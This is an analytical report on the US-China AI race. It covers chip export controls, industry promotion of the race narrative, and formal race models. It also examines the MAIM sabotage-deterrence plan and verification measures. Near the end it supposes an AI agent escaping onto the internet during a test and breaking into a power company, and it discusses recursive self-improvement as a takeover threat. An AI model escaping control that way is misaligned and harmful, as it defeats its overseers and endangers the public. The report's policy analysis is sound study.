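Whether the export controls work depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself. They leave Chinese developers short of chips if Huawei can't make enough, but otherwise they mostly cost Nvidia sales. On ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire said that the Commerce Department put Huawei's output for the year at 200,000 chips, while many others thought it could make millions, and that there was "legitimate uncertainty".

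An overestimate of Huawei has the opposite effect from an overestimate of Soviet missiles. It supports fewer restrictions, because there seems little point in withholding what the rival already has. An overestimate of Chinese models can be used to argue either for tighter controls, to stop China catching up, or for dropping the controls, on the grounds that they have failed. Someone who hears that a politician is "exaggerating the Chinese threat" therefore can't tell which policy the politician wants.

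The number of chips may matter less than the dispute suggests. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* mentions reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest chips in a year, and puts their combined computing capacity at less than 1% of what Huawei's American competitors produce. Four times as many chips would still provide less than 4%. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year. Feith favors strict controls and the institute has long supported them, but a fairly large error in either figure would not change the conclusion.

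President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips in China. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the administration says sales will increase American chipmakers' market share and preserve the American lead in hardware. White House adviser David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. His argument is partly about the future, so it can be right even if Huawei makes few chips now, provided that export controls would push Huawei to make many more later and that sales would discourage it from doing so.

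### How companies have promoted the race

The story of a race with China has been useful to many American companies. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and colleagues, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which traces how the industry has used this story since 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead in AI. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* saying that America must win the "AI War".

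In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had used the claim as a sales pitch. Altman made it seven years before the commission proposed an American project in response to a supposed Chinese race to build AGI. In 2025, OpenAI's comments on the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules for training data.

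Some of those who gave the warnings also gained from the response. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. The chief executive of Palantir, a software company, says either America or its adversaries will "own AI", and the company has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar building program. He soon started an investment fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers.

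Officials repeatedly heard about the Chinese threat from people with something to sell. An official who treated each warning as separate evidence would have counted the same evidence more than once. This doesn't prove that the companies caused the policies, because the Pentagon has its own analysts and its own reasons to worry about China, and it would have bought software from somebody anyway.

Transformer accepts that some of the companies have legitimate concerns. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Freeman Spogli Institute that a lead of six to nine months in hacking ability "really matters" for national security, which is a reasonable view given what the best models can now do. OpenAI says it wants AI built on democratic principles to prevail over AI built by an authoritarian state. Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

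The companies also want different things, which makes a coordinated deception unlikely. Anthropic asks for stricter chip controls and Nvidia asks for looser ones, and both say their policy would help America beat China. Strict controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic little because it doesn't sell chips, while Nvidia loses customers. Each company's view of China fits its business, but each could still sincerely believe what it says.

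Critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China.

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes too far when it suggests that the Chinese threat is only a performance to justify unpopular data centers. The article is right that the industry needs a justification, since a Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans oppose building data centers in their area. But companies can exaggerate a competitor that is real, and government testers have found that some Chinese models can write working attack code.

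### Whether American companies can afford to slow down

The estimate of China's progress now matters most in a dispute over whether to slow AI development, which began in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger that uncontrolled AI could threaten human survival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. President Trump called the warnings of extinction a "hoax" and suggested that slowing down would help China. He said that whoever wins AI "wins everything" and that the United States was ahead.

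Amodei limited his own proposal in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, above all China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore also wants to make that lead as large as possible, which would give American companies more room to slow down.

The size of the American lead directly affects policy. Suppose Chinese developers would need six and a half months to reach today's American level, and American companies pause development for three months. If the Chinese developers continue at their usual speed, they will still be three and a half months behind when the Americans resume. But if the lead is only three months, they will have caught up by then.

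Published estimates cover that whole range. Chhabra's figure is six to nine months. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at only two to three months, without explaining the estimate. Despite believing that China is so close, the author opposes treating AI as a race and wants the United States to concentrate on spreading AI through its economy and protecting workers.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". Amodei's company gives the same estimate, but he treats the lead as time that can be used for safety. A more accurate estimate would not settle this disagreement, because the two men differ about how the time should be used.

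Subtracting the length of a pause from the American lead may also overstate how much ground the US would lose. 80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up partly with American help. If Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying new American models, they will have less to copy during a pause. If, for illustration, a third of their progress depended on copying, they would gain only two months on the Americans in a three-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag in models for about ten years while catching up in chips. A country with that strategy has less to gain from a short American pause than one that is trying to reach AGI first.

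Nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on copying, and Chinese developers with unused ideas could continue for a while without it. A long pause would also give them a reason to try for the lead, and they may not have such a reason now.

Even someone who mainly wants cooperation may have reason to build up a lead. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* that Beijing is more likely to agree to safety measures if the United States is comfortably ahead. But seeking a lead could also make cooperation harder. Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the American plan's talk of a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

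Hardly anyone says how large an American lead over China would be comfortable. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and got no clear answer. In practice, Qian writes, the answer seems to be the larger the better. If no lead is ever large enough, American companies can't use a better estimate of China's AI to decide when to slow down. Officials who want the estimate to matter would first have to name a number, such as a six-month lead on an agreed set of tests, and say what they would do if the lead were larger or smaller.

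## Racing and sabotage when the rival's progress is uncertain

A government that thinks its rival is about to build a far more powerful AI may rush its own developers, who then skip safety work, or it may try to sabotage the rival's project. Researchers have modeled mathematically how beliefs about a rival affect safety. A much-discussed deterrence plan relies on threats of sabotage, and it can work only if governments can recognize a dangerous project from outside.

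### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that capability matters much more than risk-taking.

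Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ / e), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 20% if the lead is 0.8 and 70% if the lead is 0.3.

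The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because each team expects to win half the time, so neither feels weak enough to gamble. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risks. The stronger team still wins, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close in capability, even if both are strong. This happens more often, so full information is more dangerous than private information in the second and third rows. It is safer in the last row, where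 enmity is low and capability matters little.

### How luck changes the result

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up for two states but added luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how reliably a small lead wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

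When a model of the race includes luck, public knowledge of both states' capabilities usually makes the race safer than private knowledge does. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Cutting safety gains little if luck largely decides the winner, so the benefit of public knowledge then outweighs the harm. Public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens when decisiveness is above about 6.

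The two papers therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Whether the United States and China should want to know more about each other's AI depends on how decisive a small lead would be, and nobody has measured that. A lead of a few months would be very decisive if the country ahead could use its AI to build better AI and leave everyone behind, but much less so if armies and companies took years to use each advance.

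Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to four historical cases. They rate the space race as risky because the rivals were close and knew it, and the missile race as risky because the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. They see less risk in South Africa's secret nuclear program and in the restraint of countries that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knowing they were far behind. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. South Africa, which built six bombs, is an odd example of a state close to the leaders. The model is about accidents, but the missile race mainly produced more missiles.

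### When a state wrongly thinks its rival is close

The leader's rule in *Racing to the Precipice* shows what could happen if a state were sure of something false, a case neither model includes. With enmity at 1, a leader that knows it is 0.8 ahead would accept a 20% chance of disaster. If it wrongly thinks its lead is 0.3, it would accept a 70% chance, even though it would have won without the extra risk.

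Overestimating a rival's progress is especially dangerous for a state that is comfortably ahead, as the United States is on public tests. An American developer that believed China was one month behind, when the real lag was eight months, might drop safety tests that it had plenty of time to run.

Overestimating the rival can have the opposite effect on a state that is behind, because the race may look hopeless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents another model of risky technology races, finds that a laggard with only moderate hostility toward the leader does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. But if the two are bitter enemies, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous in the same model, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

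The first atomic bomb is often cited as an example of a race against an imaginary competitor. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely but still worried about it until the first test. Fear of Germany probably explains why the project started better than it explains why the scientists accepted that risk, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

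*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which fear of coming second makes players deploy early, however large the possible catastrophe. Waiting does little to protect a state if its rival's accident would harm it just as much. Leaders might therefore keep racing even if they understood how bad a disaster could be, although standard investment theory treats a larger possible loss as a reason to wait.

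### The plan to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a different way to restrain a race, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Their argument has five premises:

1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
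2. The major powers understand this and watch each other's AI projects.
3. They can recognize a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from an ordinary AI service.
4. They are able and willing to sabotage it. They would start with covert interference in training and could move up to cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities.
5. Every power expects this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

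The main example of a dangerous project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state attacks because of what it believes a rival is about to do, so a mistaken assessment could start the conflict. Mutual assured destruction depends less on such judgments, because a state retaliates after an attack that is hard to miss.

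The premises also all have to be true at once. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assesses its own version of them, focused on China, and gives the first a probability of about 70%, partly on the expectation that China will become more aware of AI's importance. If, for illustration, each of the five premises above had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17%.

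### Whether states could recognize a dangerous project

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers concentrates on the premise that states can see what their rivals are doing. It identifies four problems:

- **Proxies:** Chips and data centers can understate a rival's progress, as they did with DeepSeek's R1.
- **Speed:** A developer might make a breakthrough and use it before its rival had confirmed anything.
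- **Dispersed work:** At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some at several sites, and spies would have to follow all of them.
- **Espionage:** Spying to monitor a project looks the same as spying to copy it, so both sides will try to block it, and a failed operation could cause a crisis.

Dispersed work is probably the least serious of these problems. A bid for superintelligence would likely need a lot of computing power, which a country would struggle to gather unnoticed. Speed is more serious, because a government can't make up for a lack of time by watching more sites.

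These problems could lead to either of the two errors Arnold fears, sabotaging a harmless project or missing a breakthrough. Waiting for more evidence makes the first error less likely but leaves less time to stop a dangerous project.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, accepts that states won't sit by while a rival builds it. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the plan with seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems with nearly all of them:

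| Condition | Problem with MAIM |
|---|---|
| A state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Fully automated research comes so late that little time may remain to react |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do |
| Rivals can communicate it clearly | Progress is gradual, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack |
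| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to act | Open attacks could escalate |
| The threatened cost is greater than the gain | A delay is a small cost compared with world dominance |
| The other state responds to costs and benefits | Uncertainty could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run fails can restart it from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed both sides down. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

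MIRI also finds a circular argument. States are supposed to threaten sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But they need inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, and the threat is not very convincing if they can't tell when to carry it out.

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND made a related criticism, which Mazarr summarizes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on the rival's progress would not be reliable enough to justify a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for starting one. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also argued that the threat of attack might not deter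 a state, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it.

### How well the defenders answer

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The reply appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which had also published Arnold's criticism.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence because a victim of sabotage might not know who had attacked it. In their best answer, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it. But secret sabotage creates another chance for false positives, since a developer whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may blame its rival.

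They also argue convincingly that deterrence does not require an exact red line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring military retaliation, and no rival has taken the grid down. This doesn't answer MIRI's point about monitoring, though, because automated research inside a data center is harder to detect than a blackout.

Critics object that stopping an AI project would set a state back as much as suffering an attack. Defenders of MAIM reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and might choose less risky methods. This answer is reasonable, but it supports the weaker claim that MAIM would delay a race.

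MAIM's defenders are less convincing on false alarms. They say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a plan for states to prepare sabotage should reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, and it can do so only if states get better information. The defenders rely on inspections and other forms of verification to provide it, which they describe as promising but at an early stage. They expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept these measures, a step MIRI considers circular.

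The disagreement about speed is factual. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days to weeks. Mazarr expects gradual, uneven progress, with no single moment at which a country could seize control, in which case MAIM would be mostly unnecessary.

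The defenders reply that states do have the means to sabotage a rival's project, because frontier projects need huge data centers that are hard to put underground, most labs have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. These weaknesses may be less useful against China. It rents perhaps a third of its computing power abroad, so an attacker would also have to interfere with data centers in other countries.

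### How fear of a false alarm leads to hiding or striking

A state with no secret AI project still has reason to fear sabotage, because a rival may believe that the project exists. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller describes preventive attack as the most relevant path from the AI race to war. Such an attack could target a rival's "real or imagined progress", so leaders' beliefs about that progress matter more than how advanced the rival is.

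A state that fears being attacked by mistake can move its chips to smaller sites, guard them better and tell its engineers to say nothing. To its rival, this may look like a secret project. Suppose American analysts think there is a 14% chance that China has such a project, and would support sabotage only if the chance were above 50%. They then see China hiding its chips. If they think 90% of countries with a secret project would do this, and only 10% of countries without one, their estimate rises to 59% and they support sabotage.

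But the threat of sabotage gives innocent countries a reason to hide too. If 60% of them now do so, the probability that a country that hides has a project is about 20%. Analysts who used figures from before the threat would recommend attacking a project that probably doesn't exist.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar mistake when they write that if a rival protects its project and refuses to negotiate despite growing pressure, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. A refusal to negotiate is some evidence of hostility, but a state that only wants to survive an attack prompted by a false alarm would also protect its data centers. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND recommend such protection as a way to prevent conflict in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

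A country that could survive its rival's breakthrough would lose less by waiting, so it would need stronger evidence before attacking. A weak warning would then be less likely to start a war, an advantage that threats don't offer.

Fear can also push a state to strike first. Arnold describes the reasoning: if they think we are close to superintelligence, they will attack, and if they attack we lose, so we must attack before they do. Each side knows that the other can reason this way, which makes waiting seem more dangerous. This can happen even if neither side has a superintelligence project.

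There is little sign of such a spiral so far. MIRI asked in 2025 why nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage against AI projects, apart from export controls. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. Mueller adds that if China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy, it would gain more from spying on American labs than from destroying them. The danger would probably be greater during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, when each side already expected an attack.

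The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the long period of ambiguity before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, so faster and more open development could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. The race models support Brundage more if a small lead is decisive. Otherwise, Kreps's case is stronger, but it then depends on openness, which countries could pursue without going faster.

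### Measures that reduce ambiguity

Governments could prevent some false alarms by giving each other better evidence, but this is hard with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors who look closely enough to tell them apart will also see military and commercial secrets.

| Measure | False positive it could prevent | Secrets it might expose | What it could miss |
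|---|---|---|---|
| Declared facilities | Mistaking a new cloud data center for a secret project | Locations of possible targets; chips obtained despite export controls | Sites missing from the list |
| Inspections | Mistaking a service for users for a training run or automated research | Code, model weights, customers' data and security arrangements | Work at other sites or after the visit |
| Shared tests | Believing that an unreleased model is much stronger than it is | The model's strengths and weaknesses; the testers' private questions | Models that the developer doesn't submit |
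| Incident channel | Mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack | Which system failed; how the other side detected it | Lies about what happened |

Declaring facilities would be the easiest step, because satellites can already find most large data centers. A declaration would add each site's owner and purpose, which photographs can't show. It would be less useful for sites below about 10 MW, which are hard to find from above. China might also leave out smuggled Nvidia chips for reasons unrelated to a secret project, and an analyst who later found them could easily mistake the omission for evidence of one.

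Only inspections could directly check what the chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine the code and computing jobs at a site and report only whether they comply with an agreement, so that inspectors learn almost nothing else. But both countries would have to trust that system, and either might suspect the other of tampering with it. Arnold objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

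Shared tests could correct an exaggerated fear of an unreleased model, but they could also intensify the race, as the race models predict. If the tests showed China was eight months behind, American companies would have less reason to cut safety. If they showed it was one month behind, and both countries thought a small lead would be decisive, both might race harder. This is a problem for defenders of MAIM, who want more transparency but also believe a small lead could be decisive. They could reduce it by checking only whether a rival is running automated research, without publishing how capable its models are.

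Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The markings could stop an analyst from mistaking a bank's AI for an army's, but they would help little if an army could secretly run an unmarked civilian model.

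An incident channel is the easiest measure to adopt, and the United States and China may soon have one. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit, the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. If an AI agent escaped onto the internet during a Chinese company's test and broke into an American power company, the Chinese government could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident and help stop the agent. Without the channel, American officials might take the break-in for the start of an attack, or for proof that China had a far better hacking system than anyone had known.

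A dialogue could also help the two governments agree in advance on which incidents to report and how soon. But a government could use either arrangement to lie, so even a true statement may not be believed. In 1997 Russia truthfully denied conducting a nuclear test, and Washington took more than two months to accept the denial. Beijing's explanation would be more convincing if it came with records of the agent's test that American specialists could compare with the traces on the power company's network. Those records might reveal how the agent worked, so it would help if the two governments agreed before an incident on the minimum they would have to share.
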